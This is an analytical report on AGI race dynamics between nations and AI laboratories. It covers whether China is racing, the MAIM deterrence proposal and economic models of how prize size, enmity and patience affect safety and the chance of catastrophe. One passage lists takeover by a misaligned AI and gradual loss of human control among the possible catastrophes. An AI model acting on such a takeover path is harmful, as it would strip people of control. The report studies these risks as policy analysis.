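Analysts disagree about whether China is trying to reach AGI first. If it were, more of the American effort would count as self-defence. In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh looked for signs of such a race in Chinese rhetoric, investment and concentration of resources, and did not find them. He concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use his work, as do Rendall and colleagues. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits his view, because it set targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI but no date for AGI. The targets for new smart devices and agents were above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

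Xi Jinping's public remarks suggest the same. In July 2026 he said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), and he later proposed a shared open-source community for the BRICS countries. One would expect this both from a leader who wanted to share AI and from one who was behind and wanted to stop the front-runner from extending its lead.

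Other evidence is less comforting. NBC News reported in October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, and that Alibaba's chief executive had just described it as his company's goal. The U.S.-China commission wrote in 2024 that China was seeking global dominance in several technologies, including AI. Its 2026 report added that the Chinese army is trying to get Nvidia's best chips, according to CNBC reporting relayed by UA.News. The House Homeland Security Committee believes that China gives away state-subsidized models to make other countries dependent, and that it has already begun to charge for the results.

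The committee and Ó hÉigeartaigh may both be right. A government can seek influence through worldwide adoption of its AI without trying to build AGI before anyone else. Releasing open models counts slightly against a secret plan for global dominance, since a country that expected its lead in AI to bring dominance would be unlikely to let foreigners download its best models. It could, however, release its second-best models and keep the best private.

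China's shortage of chips makes its leaders' ambitions harder to judge. A country with much less computing power than its rival would sensibly focus on using AI widely, whatever its leaders would prefer. On the public evidence up to the end of 2026, China appears to be focused more on spreading AI and catching up than on staking everything on reaching AGI first. Its leaders might choose differently if they had more chips, or if they came to believe that America meant to shut them out for good.

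### Whether a nation should race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum strengthen the case for racing before they argue against it. The case rests on four assumptions, ranging from the feasibility of AGI to the presence of a racing rival, and they add three more considerations. AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so waiting would delay those benefits. Safety researchers may need advanced systems both to study and to help with their work, so slowing the race might also slow safety research. And once AI speeds up AI research, a small lead might quickly become a large one.

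Their main objection is that the winner would still face most of the dangers. They list five possible catastrophes: an AI with the wrong goals takes over; someone uses an obedient AI to seize power; a rival starts a war to prevent its own defeat; repeated disruptions bring society down; or competition leads people to gradually hand control to machines. Making AI do what its builders intend would prevent only the first. Preventing the others depends on treaties, laws and institutions, and diplomacy does not speed up at the same rate as computing.

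Racing also undermines the safety research its supporters rely on. Tests that find a model too dangerous to release are useful only if the developer can stop. And if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

The two philosophers also doubt that the advantage would be large. An AI at capability level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but gain little against one at level 29. Rivals can stay close by stealing from the leader. AI companies' security is generally thought to be at two or three on a scale of one to five, and only five would keep out a top-priority operation by a powerful state. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of the leader's models. The House Homeland Security Committee, though it comes from the opposite political direction, supports this point by attributing much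 of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, might open a wider gap. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the faster it went, the more likely everyone would be to lose control of the AI, in which case no government would have the advantage.

They adjust their payoffs accordingly.

| Outcome for one government | Case for racing | After the objections |
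|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 |
| Both sides race | 2 | 1 |
| It alone holds back | 0 | 0 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. This is true only of strict dominance, which requires racing to be better in every case. If the other side holds back, the government gets 3 whether it races or not. If the other side races, the government gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so a nervous government that looked only at this table would still race.

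The argument therefore needs Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's further premise that a government that races makes its rival more likely to race. Suppose the rival is certain to race if the government does. Racing then yields 1. If *p* is the chance that the rival races anyway, holding back yields 3 × (1 − *p*), which is more than 1 if *p* is below two-thirds. On the original figures, racing yields 2, and holding back is better only if *p* is below one-third. These thresholds are illustrative, because only the order of the payoffs has any basis. But the dependence on *p* explains why people argue so much about China. Someone has a reason to favour racing if they think Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and to oppose it if they think Beijing mostly reacts to Washington.

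Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a government should do even if it were certain about its rival, partly because human extinction may be far worse than the rival's victory.

### How a bid for dominance invites attack

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, and most dangerous, if the beliefs that make it attractive are true. They reason that if superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest, its rivals have a reason to go to war before it is built. Racing also makes the builders more likely to lose control of it. And if the United States won, whoever controlled the superintelligence could use it against American democracy.

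The threat of war depends on rivals also believing that superintelligence could bring dominance. Rendall and colleagues suspect that most policymakers would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either nuclear power attacking the other over activity that looks harmless. They are less confident about what would happen if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government facing permanent defeat might accept such a risk again.

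Dan Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI) proposed a policy based on this danger in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would derail any rival project aimed at superintelligence, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks if necessary, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. Because every state would expect this, none would attempt such a project. They objected to a Manhattan Project for AI because it assumes that rivals would do nothing while another state acquired power over them.

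If they are right, a government that announces a crash programme for dominance gives its rivals both a reason to act against it and a target, while one that improves its cyber defences gives them much less of either. The threat of such action should discourage open bids for dominance. It might also encourage secret ones, and a rival that suspects a secret project has to guess where it is.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might buy time but doubt it would last. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without huge data centres, and bombing cannot destroy an algorithm. As projects become harder to hack, missiles may be the only threat left, and a mistake about what is inside a building could then start a nuclear war. MAIM also works only if every government involved already believes the others would carry it out.

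### The case for a democratic lead

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) contains the best-known defence of seeking a lead in AI. He proposed that a coalition of democracies build powerful AI quickly, protect its supply of chips, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would be better off accepting the same terms than holding out. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which the democracies stayed ahead permanently.

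Someone who expects one side to end up far ahead has good reasons to prefer that it be a coalition of democracies. Elections, courts and a free press limit what a government can do with its power, and the members of a coalition can restrain one another. The coalition's offer to share also gives outsiders something to lose if they sabotage the project. Leopold Aschenbrenner added that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it by pausing to make its AI safe, which a country level with its rival cannot do.

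Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan requires a great deal to go right. America would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a war, and then either frighten Beijing into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. It would also have to want the safety rules. There was a small test of this in September 2026, when Amodei, who had argued for the lead, asked the industry to give up some speed so that safety measures could catch up, and President Trump replied that he wanted to stay ahead. Trump has since signed a voluntary accord with the companies and agreed to a dialogue with China, but a lead makes nobody safer unless whoever holds it is willing to give up some of it for safety.

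Amodei's plan also aims at dominance, though of a defensive and fairly generous kind. Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes a democratic world republic, and a coalition that gradually took in everyone and that nobody could challenge would come close to being a singleton. The plan's supporters can argue that the alternative is rule by a dictatorship. That may be an excellent reason to want supremacy, but they still want more than safety from attack.

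### If governments wanted only parity

Chinese chipmakers still trail Nvidia, and the commission's 2026 report found a significant gap in computing power, so China would have to keep racing even if it wanted only parity. The United States, if it wanted only parity, could slow down until China drew level. Giving up the aim of dominance would therefore weaken the American push more than the Chinese one.

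Inspectors cannot count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so a careful government will want a margin for error. If American officials could be wrong by six months about China's progress, they need to appear six months ahead to be sure they are not behind. Chinese officials may reason the same way, and the two governments cannot both have the margin they want. This security dilemma can arise even if neither government wants supremacy.

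If the United States wanted only to protect itself, the Pentagon would still buy most of what it buys now, because intelligence, cyber defence and drones are useful for that. Faster permits for data centres would probably remain too, since politicians also want economic growth. Export controls might be reduced to those that keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons. A crash programme to reach AGI first would be hard to justify unless China had started one.

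If the United States sought parity instead of a permanent lead, its opposition to international limits would change most. A limit that kept the two countries level would then give it what it wanted, as long as it could check that the other side was complying. A government that wants to stay ahead permanently would lose that lead under the same limit, even if inspections were perfect. Private spending would probably fall very little at first, because the state funds only a small share of it and companies would still be competing for customers. But those companies could no longer count on Washington to reject a common rule on their behalf.

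## What a larger prize does to effort and risk

A developer who wants to rule the world as well as sell AI has more to win than one who only wants to sell it, so the simplest way to model a singleton ambition is as a larger prize. If developers risk only money, they raise their spending in proportion to the prize. If racing could also cause a catastrophe that would destroy the prize along with everything else, enlarging an already large prize makes them only slightly more reckless.

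### Racing that costs only money

Economists often describe such rivalry as a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, which works like a raffle. Every dollar buys one ticket, and a rival's chance of winning is its share of all the tickets. A rival that spends *x* while the others together spend *Y* expects to gain

*V × x / (x + Y) − x*

where *V* is the prize. It keeps buying tickets until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar. When *n* equal rivals all do this, each spends *(n − 1)V/n²*.

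Three rivals competing for a prize of 90 therefore spend 20 each. If a wish to dominate makes the prize worth 135 to each of them, they spend 30 each. The prize's value and the spending both rise by half, so the rivals' combined spending remains two-thirds of the prize's value.

The increase is much smaller if only one of the three rivals has the ambition. That rival spends 33.75, and the other two, who now have less chance of winning, cut back from 20 to about 16.9 each. Total spending rises from 60 to 67.5, a quarter of the increase that three ambitious rivals would cause. Even this may overstate the short-run effect on AI, because chips and electricity are scarce and some of the extra money would only raise their prices.

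### Racing that endangers the prize

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) also models competition as a raffle, but its players improve their odds by loosening restrictions on a dangerous technology, which uses no resources. If anyone loosens them past a threshold that nobody knows in advance, everyone is destroyed. Each player gets −1 in a catastrophe, 0 for surviving and losing, and *π* for winning. The parameter *α* measures decisiveness. When it is near zero, everyone has the same chance of winning, and when it is very high, the strongest player almost always wins.

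Polborn's examples come from the atomic bomb, which some physicists feared might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, at first thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any such risk, which corresponds to a *π* of zero. He later went ahead when calculations put the chance slightly below three in a million. Albert Speer recalled that Hitler was unhappy at the thought of the earth under his rule turning into a glowing star. Speer is not the most reliable witness, but wanting to rule the earth does give someone a reason to avoid destroying it.

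If risk rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen, and the players settle on the safest level that none of them wants to exceed, Polborn's formula for the chance of catastrophe with *N* players is

*1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)]*

With three players and an *α* of 3, the formula gives these values (own arithmetic):

| Value of winning, where catastrophe costs 1 | Chance of catastrophe |
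|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 11% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 10 | 61% |
| Unlimited | 67% |

Doubling a small prize nearly doubles the risk, but raising a prize of 10 without limit adds only six points to the risk. A player who could win an enormous prize would also lose it in a catastrophe, so past a certain point a larger prize strengthens both the wish to win and the wish to survive.

Few people would be near that point. A player with a *π* of 1 would be indifferent between losing for certain and tossing a coin between winning and killing everyone. Polborn expects almost everybody to refuse such a bet, whatever the prize. A larger prize would therefore still make a substantial difference for people with ordinary attitudes to death.

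A single ambitious developer can also raise the risk for everyone. Suppose two developers value winning at 0.1 and a third values it at 1. In the raffle, the first two would cut back. In Polborn's model, they loosen their restrictions to match the third, and everyone's risk rises from 6% to 33%. Once the third developer has loosened its restrictions, caution no longer protects the other two and only makes them more likely to lose. This result depends on Polborn's assumption that only the loosest restrictions affect the risk. If every careful developer made the world somewhat safer, the other two would have a reason to stay careful.

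### Gan's three laboratories

Gan (2026) models a similar contest among AI laboratories numerically in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The race covers a takeoff period, which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Laboratories divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and capability research, which produces stronger models. Gan fixes safety research at 5%, so each laboratory chooses only how much of the other 95% to put into capability research.

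Cutting research from 50% of a laboratory's computing to 25% lengthens the takeoff only from 18 months to 22. The delay is small because a laboratory needs four times the computing to double its pace, and because its stock of chips doubles every six months however fast it goes, so a slower laboratory reaches the later stages with many more chips.

Delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new model arrives, and what they learn protects every later model too. But it also means that everyone spends longer living with models that are already dangerous. Gan adds up the danger over the whole takeoff as a cumulative hazard *H*, from which the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). The value of a month is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces *H*. At the racing speed it is 0.083, which would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

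A laboratory will accept the delay only if a month of it is worth more than the laboratory loses by waiting. Suppose that each of three laboratories has a business worth $1 trillion (Gan's *B*), which it keeps if everyone survives, and that the winner gets another $3 trillion (Gan's *Π*). A laboratory that is level with its rivals has a one-in-three chance of the prize, so it stands to lose $2 trillion in a catastrophe, made up of its business and an expected $1 trillion from the prize. Gan writes decisiveness as *κ*, and each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^*κ*. If *κ* is 0.075, as Gan assumes, a month's head start raises the chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. That is worth $50 billion, or 2.5% of what the laboratory has at stake. Getting the money a month sooner is worth another 0.25%, the monthly discount rate *r*.

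The laboratory therefore gains 2.75% by saving a month. It produces only a third of the industry's hazard, so its own delay achieves only a third of what a delay by all three would. It accepts the delay only if the value of a month is at least three times 2.75%, or 8.25%. For *N* laboratories, the hurdle is

*Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where π = Π/(Π + NB)*

In this formula *π* is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to lose, here one half. Of the 8.25%, 7.5 percentage points come from the contest, 0.25 from discounting, and 0.5 from each laboratory ignoring two-thirds of the hazard that its speed creates. A common rule sets one research share for all the laboratories, so none gets ahead, and it takes the whole hazard into account. The hurdle therefore falls to the discount rate, 0.25%.

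| | Share of computing for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard it creates | 3.1% | 37 months (from Gan's formula) | 33% |
| The prize goes to a laboratory chosen by lot | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

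Even with a research share of 0.06%, the takeoff ends within six years, because computing would by then have grown almost 3,000-fold. Companies may not keep buying chips at that rate if they hardly use them for research.

The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on the order in which Gan removes the causes, as it did earlier for the laboratory budget divided between profit and dominance. A common rule would cut the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. If Gan first removes the contest by giving out the prize by lot, the chance falls by 63 points, or 91% of that total. If each laboratory first has to count all the hazard it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards provides only 39% of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because each laboratory ignores two-thirds of its hazard, which triples the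 effect of every reason to hurry, including the prize. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, removing the contest provides 69% of the reduction if done first and 20% if done second, or 44% on average.

These shares are attributable to the whole prize, whatever it consists of, so a singleton ambition can account only for the part of them that comes from wanting power.

### Doubling the prize

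Gan's formula also gives the hurdle for other prizes, with three laboratories and the same discount rate and decisiveness. The hurdles below are this report's own calculations, while the speeds come from cases Gan calculated.

| Prize | Hurdle, per month | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75% | 55 months | 12% |
| *B* | 4.5% | About 29 months | 49% |
| 1.5*B* | 5.75% | Between 18 and 28 months | Between 53% and 75% |
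| 3*B* (Gan's baseline) | 8.25% | 18 months | 75% |
| 6*B* | 10.75% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 30*B* | 14.4% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Unlimited | 15.75% | 14.6 months | 81% |

With a prize of 1.5*B*, and so a hurdle of 5.75%, takeoff would probably take between 22 and 28 months. The paper doesn't model that hurdle, but it has a case at 5.0%, where takeoff takes 27.7 months, and a fitted variant at about 6.8%, where laboratories put 25% of their computing into research and takeoff takes 22 months. At 8.3%, takeoff takes 18 months. A hurdle of 10.6% already drives research to 95% of computing, the most that Gan allows, so any higher hurdle gives the same takeoff of 14.6 months.

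The hurdle would level off even without that limit. If the prize in the example were $30 trillion instead of $3 trillion, a month's lead would be worth $500 billion, ten times as much. But each laboratory would then stand to lose $11 trillion in a catastrophe, so the lead would be worth only 4.5% of that loss. A month's lead is never worth more than 5% of the loss, however large the prize. The hurdle's ceiling is therefore 15.75%, which is three times 5% plus 0.75% for discounting.

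The effect of a singleton ambition therefore depends on the size of the existing commercial prize. If the commercial prize is 3*B* and the ambition doubles it, the takeoff shortens by about three and a half months and the chance of catastrophe rises by six percentage points. If the commercial prize is only *B* and the ambition adds another 2*B*, the takeoff shortens by about 11 months and the chance of catastrophe rises from 49% to 75%. Adding the same 2*B* to a prize of 30*B* would change nothing.

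A rather different model has the same feature. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled developers who complete a fixed number of steps, earn some income at each step, and win a large prize at the end. A developer who ignores safety works *s* times as fast but, with probability *p*, loses everything. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, write out the payoffs of this race. When the prize far outweighs the income along the way, two safe developers share it at the end, while two unsafe ones share it *s* times sooner but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. The size of the prize multiplies both payoffs, so it cancels out when they are compared. Everyone is better off if all developers are safe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, but developers who copy whoever is doing best become safe only when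 *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If ignoring safety makes developers 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%, and they stay the same if the prize is ten times as large.

In this model, a larger prize matters when it outweighs the income earned along the way. With a prize of 10,000 and an income of 4 per step, Han and colleagues found that reckless developers take over a race of 100 steps, where the prize is worth 100 per step, unless disaster is very likely. Over a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, and safe developers do better at the same risk of disaster. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, also concluded that the chance of an intermediate prize affects how good the eventual AGI will be. Today's AI companies already earn a great deal along the way, which gives founders who care about that income something to protect.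 A founder who cares only about the final prize may treat the income as a means of winning it.

### Decisiveness and what the losers keep

The prize looks larger to a developer who wants the winner's power. The belief that the first superintelligence will settle everything makes the contest seem more decisive, even to a developer with no wish to rule.

Gan's formula puts no ceiling on the effect of decisiveness, *κ*. Halving *κ* lowers the hurdle to 4.5%, which lengthens the takeoff to 29.4 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 49%. Doubling it raises the hurdle to 15.75%, the level an unlimited prize would produce at the original decisiveness. In the baseline, a laboratory a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time. Halving *κ* lowers that to about 44% and doubling *κ* raises it to about 75% (own arithmetic), so even the most decisive of these contests is well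 short of winner-takes-all. Polborn's result is stronger. If the contest is decisive enough, all the players drop every restriction, however little they care about winning, because each can gain the entire prize by being very slightly less restrictive than the rest.

A race could therefore become very dangerous without anyone wanting to dominate, if everyone believed that a small lead would be decisive. Conversely, a founder who wants to rule the world but thinks a six-month lead would give him little advantage has less reason to hurry than a businessman who expects the first company to take the whole market.

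The hurdle depends only on the ratio of the prize, *Π*, to what the losers have left, *B*, so halving *B* has the same effect as doubling *Π*. A singleton ambition could both raise *Π* and lower *B*, since a winner who ruled might shut its rivals down, while a market leader would leave them in business. If the other laboratories expect this, *B* falls for them too, and they race harder although their own aims have not changed. In the extreme case, a laboratory might think a rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe, known in race models as full enmity, and *B* would be zero.

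Gan's *B* is also smaller than it would be for a person. It is the value of a business, which falls to zero whether the company goes bankrupt or humanity dies out. With a prize of 3*B*, a company would be indifferent between certain defeat and a gamble with a 75% chance of catastrophe and a 25% chance of winning. Hardly anyone would accept that gamble for themselves. Executives who count their own lives and their children's have a much larger *B* than their companies do, so the commercial prize is small relative to it. They would race more slowly than Gan's laboratories, but for the same reason a strong wish for power could change their behaviour more.

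### More laboratories

In Gan's baseline, each added laboratory makes all the others race harder.

| Laboratories | Hurdle, per month | Share of computing for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Adding a fourth laboratory raises the hurdle almost exactly as much as doubling the prize. Someone who founds a laboratory to control superintelligence, or to stop someone else from controlling it, may speed up the race more by adding a competitor than by being eager to win.

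Polborn reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his model, risk is lowest with one developer, highest with two, and falls again as more join, at least when no developer values winning more than avoiding catastrophe. With many rivals, a developer that slightly loosens its restrictions is less likely to change who wins, but the developer's own death is just as bad however many others die. Gan's laboratories behave differently because the model divides a fixed industry-wide hazard among them, so each takes account of a smaller share as their number grows. When Gan instead gives each laboratory its own fixed hazard, competitive pressure peaks at three laboratories and then eases slightly. Total risk still rises throughout the calculated range, from one laboratory to five, because there are more dangerous projects.

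Polborn also co-wrote a later paper that supports Gan on this point, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves more of it to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms in the model keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026). A company in that position does not need a singleton ambition, or even the expectation of a profit, to keep racing.

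In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk reverses at the critical size. When there are few competitors, according to UChicago Harris, extra resources may make AI safer because developers can work on safety and capability together. Money that investors put up in the hope of dominance could therefore make a race between two laboratories safer but a crowded race more dangerous.

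### Patience

Someone who wants to rule may be willing to wait longer than an investor. For an investor who requires a 12% annual return, each year of delay cuts the present value of a future prize by about a tenth. A founder who expects his singleton to last for thousands of years would lose very little if it began five years later, but he would lose all of it if rushing destroyed the world.

Gan's formula shows roughly how far patience could offset a larger prize. Three laboratories run for investors who discount the future at 1% a month, with a prize of 3*B*, face a hurdle of 10.5%. Three would-be rulers who do not discount the future but have twice the prize face a hurdle of 10% (own arithmetic). The rulers would race only slightly less hard than the investors, and both groups would finish in under 16 months. Patience does little to slow either group while each laboratory can still lose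 the prize to the others.

The discount rate matters more when no laboratory can get ahead. Under a common rule, laboratories with Gan's discount rate of 0.25% a month take 69 months to finish, while laboratories with a rate of 1% a month would want to finish in fewer than 55. A patient would-be ruler who felt sure of his lead might also take his time.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find that patience favours restraint. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible development. When the more capable firm is ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. They summarise the danger of racing in one number,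 the effective hazard, and find three cases:

- If it is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and they cannot keep to the pace of safety even if both start there.
- Between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, they may settle into racing or into pacing, which means advancing only as fast as safety does.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can last, and a race in which both always go at full speed cannot.

Patient firms give more weight to the dangers that come late in a race, so they begin pacing at a lower level of hazard. If the danger jumps once, when AI gets ahead of safety, and then stays constant, patience does not affect the thresholds.

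An ambition can change what capability is worth in this model, although the model has no single prize. Suppose safety advances at half of full speed, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and the hazard is a constant 0.9. The thresholds are 0.5 and 1, so the firms may either race or pace. If a wish for power raises *α* to 3, the thresholds become 1 and 1.5, and the firms can only race. But power over a rival comes at the rival's expense. If *β* also rises to 2, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.5 (own arithmetic). The two firms can then still pace, but if they start racing, they may continue at a hazard that would have stopped them before. Such an ambition would leave an agreement possible but make it harder to recover from a breakdown.

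A founder who wants to rule in person must do so within his own lifetime, so at sixty he may be less patient than a long-term investor such as a pension fund. Someone who wants a particular kind of singleton to exist, and doesn't mind whether they live to see it, has more reason to be patient.

### What the numbers leave open

Gan's 18 months is an assumption. The length of the takeoff at full speed and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose the decisiveness that would make three laboratories race at that speed. The model therefore shows how decisive the contest must be for laboratories to race, but not that they will race.

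Under some assumptions, no strength of contest makes the model match Gan's racing speed. If the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, delay adds so much exposure to dangerous models that laboratories do better to go either much faster or much slower. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, laboratories would go faster than Gan's racing speed even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for AI catastrophe in general. Those estimates do not assume a race at full speed, so the comparison is loose. But developers who believe the danger is that low have little reason to go slowly, and a wish to rule the world is not needed to explain their haste.

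Even where the model fits, only the product of *κ* and *π* can be inferred from the speed of the race. A large prize can produce the same speed when a head start matters little as a small prize does when it matters a lot. Gan chose a prize of 3*B* and calculated the decisiveness from it.

Gan's prize is also commercial, and there are no data on how much of the actual prize is profit and how much is power. If AI leaders already want power, the 3*B* includes its value to them, and giving up that ambition would slow the race. If power were half the prize, giving it up would lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to between 22 and 28. If they want only money, the 3*B* is all profit and there is no ambition for power to give up.

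## What fear of a rival's rule does to safety and speed

Developers who want no power for themselves may still race because they fear what a rival would do with it. Two such developers can frighten each other into racing for a singleton that neither wants. Their fear may also reduce safety more than it increases spending, which makes the fear easy to overlook.

### The security dilemma among companies

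The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950 for the way states alarm one another by arming in self-defence. Robert Jervis explained in 1978 that the dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, because governments fear they could lose everything by waiting. It is also worse when a government can't tell whether its neighbour is preparing to defend itself or to attack, since weapons such as tanks can be used for both.

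Charles Glaser, another scholar of international relations, distinguishes greedy states, which want more territory or influence even when nobody threatens them, from security-seeking states, which would leave their neighbours alone if they felt safe. Both may build the same army, so each government has to guess which kind of neighbour it has. A security-seeking state can try to reassure the others by limiting its forces more than a greedy state would, but that is dangerous if one of the others is greedy.

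Companies seldom face this problem. A soft-drinks company can take its rival's customers but not its factories, because the courts and the police would stop it. But if companies believe that superintelligence would let its owner ignore the courts, they are in much the same position as states. Whoever moved first would have the advantage, and a data centre that serves customers can also train a model meant for domination. OpenAI's founders feared this kind of domination by DeepMind.

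Glaser's distinction between greed and security-seeking applies to companies too. A greedy company would want to control superintelligence even if it knew that nobody else could, while a security-seeking company would be content if nobody controlled superintelligence.

Suppose two companies are both security-seeking. Each gets 3 if neither races, 2.5 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. If they trusted each other, both would hold back. But suppose each thinks there is a chance *g* that the other is greedy and will race whatever happens. Holding back is worth 3(1 − *g*) and racing is worth 2.5(1 − *g*) + 2*g*, so racing is better if *g* is above 20%. Two security-seeking companies that each think there is a 25% chance that the other is greedy will therefore race, and each will take the other's racing as evidence that it was right to worry. Even a company that is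 sure its rival is security-seeking may race if it thinks the rival suspects it of being greedy.

None of the companies in this example has a singleton ambition, so they would stop racing only if they became less suspicious of each other.

### What enmity does to a leader's safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how enmity between teams racing to build the first powerful AI affects safety. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind which team succeeds, while a team with an enmity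 of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can overtake by choosing a level of safety just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level. Its AI then succeeds with a probability of about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up. The leader can take precautions up to the point where the runner-up is indifferent between the two:

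*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), and therefore *s* = Δ/*e*

This matches the result that Armstrong and colleagues give. If the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader can take every precaution. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

For example, with an enmity of 0.5, a leader might try a safety level of 0.6. The runner-up would overtake it with a safety level of 0.4, because it values the leader's success at only 0.3. The leader would then have to cut its own safety level to 0.4.

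None of the teams spends more as enmity rises. They have the same staff and computers whether the chance of disaster is 20% or 80%, so someone who measured the race by investment would see no difference.

The only enmity in the equation is the runner-up's. A leader that frightens its closest rival therefore has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead, so even a selfish leader has a reason not to look like a future ruler.

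A team's enmity is the difference in value between winning and losing to a rival, divided by the difference between winning and disaster, so it can come from greed as well as fear. Suppose a team values a disaster at 0, a rival's success at 80 and its own success at 100. Its enmity is 0.2. If the team develops a wish to rule and comes to value its own success at 160, its enmity rises to 0.5. Enmity also rises to 0.5 if the team still values its own success at 100 but begins to expect bad treatment from the winner, and so values a rival's success at only 50.

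Fear can raise enmity further than greed can. To bring enmity to 0.9, greed would have to raise the value of winning from 100 to 800, while fear would only have to lower the value of losing from 80 to 10. Ever larger prizes lost their effect in Gan's model because someone with an enormous amount to win also has that much to lose in a disaster, but someone who expects to be miserable under a rival has little left to protect.

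Commercial competition can also produce high enmity. If a rival's success would bankrupt a company, directors who care only about the value of its shares lose as much from that success as from a disaster. Fear of a rival's rule matters more for the people in charge, because they could find other work after a bankruptcy but could not escape a world government.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the teams are safest when they know least. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1:

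| Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |

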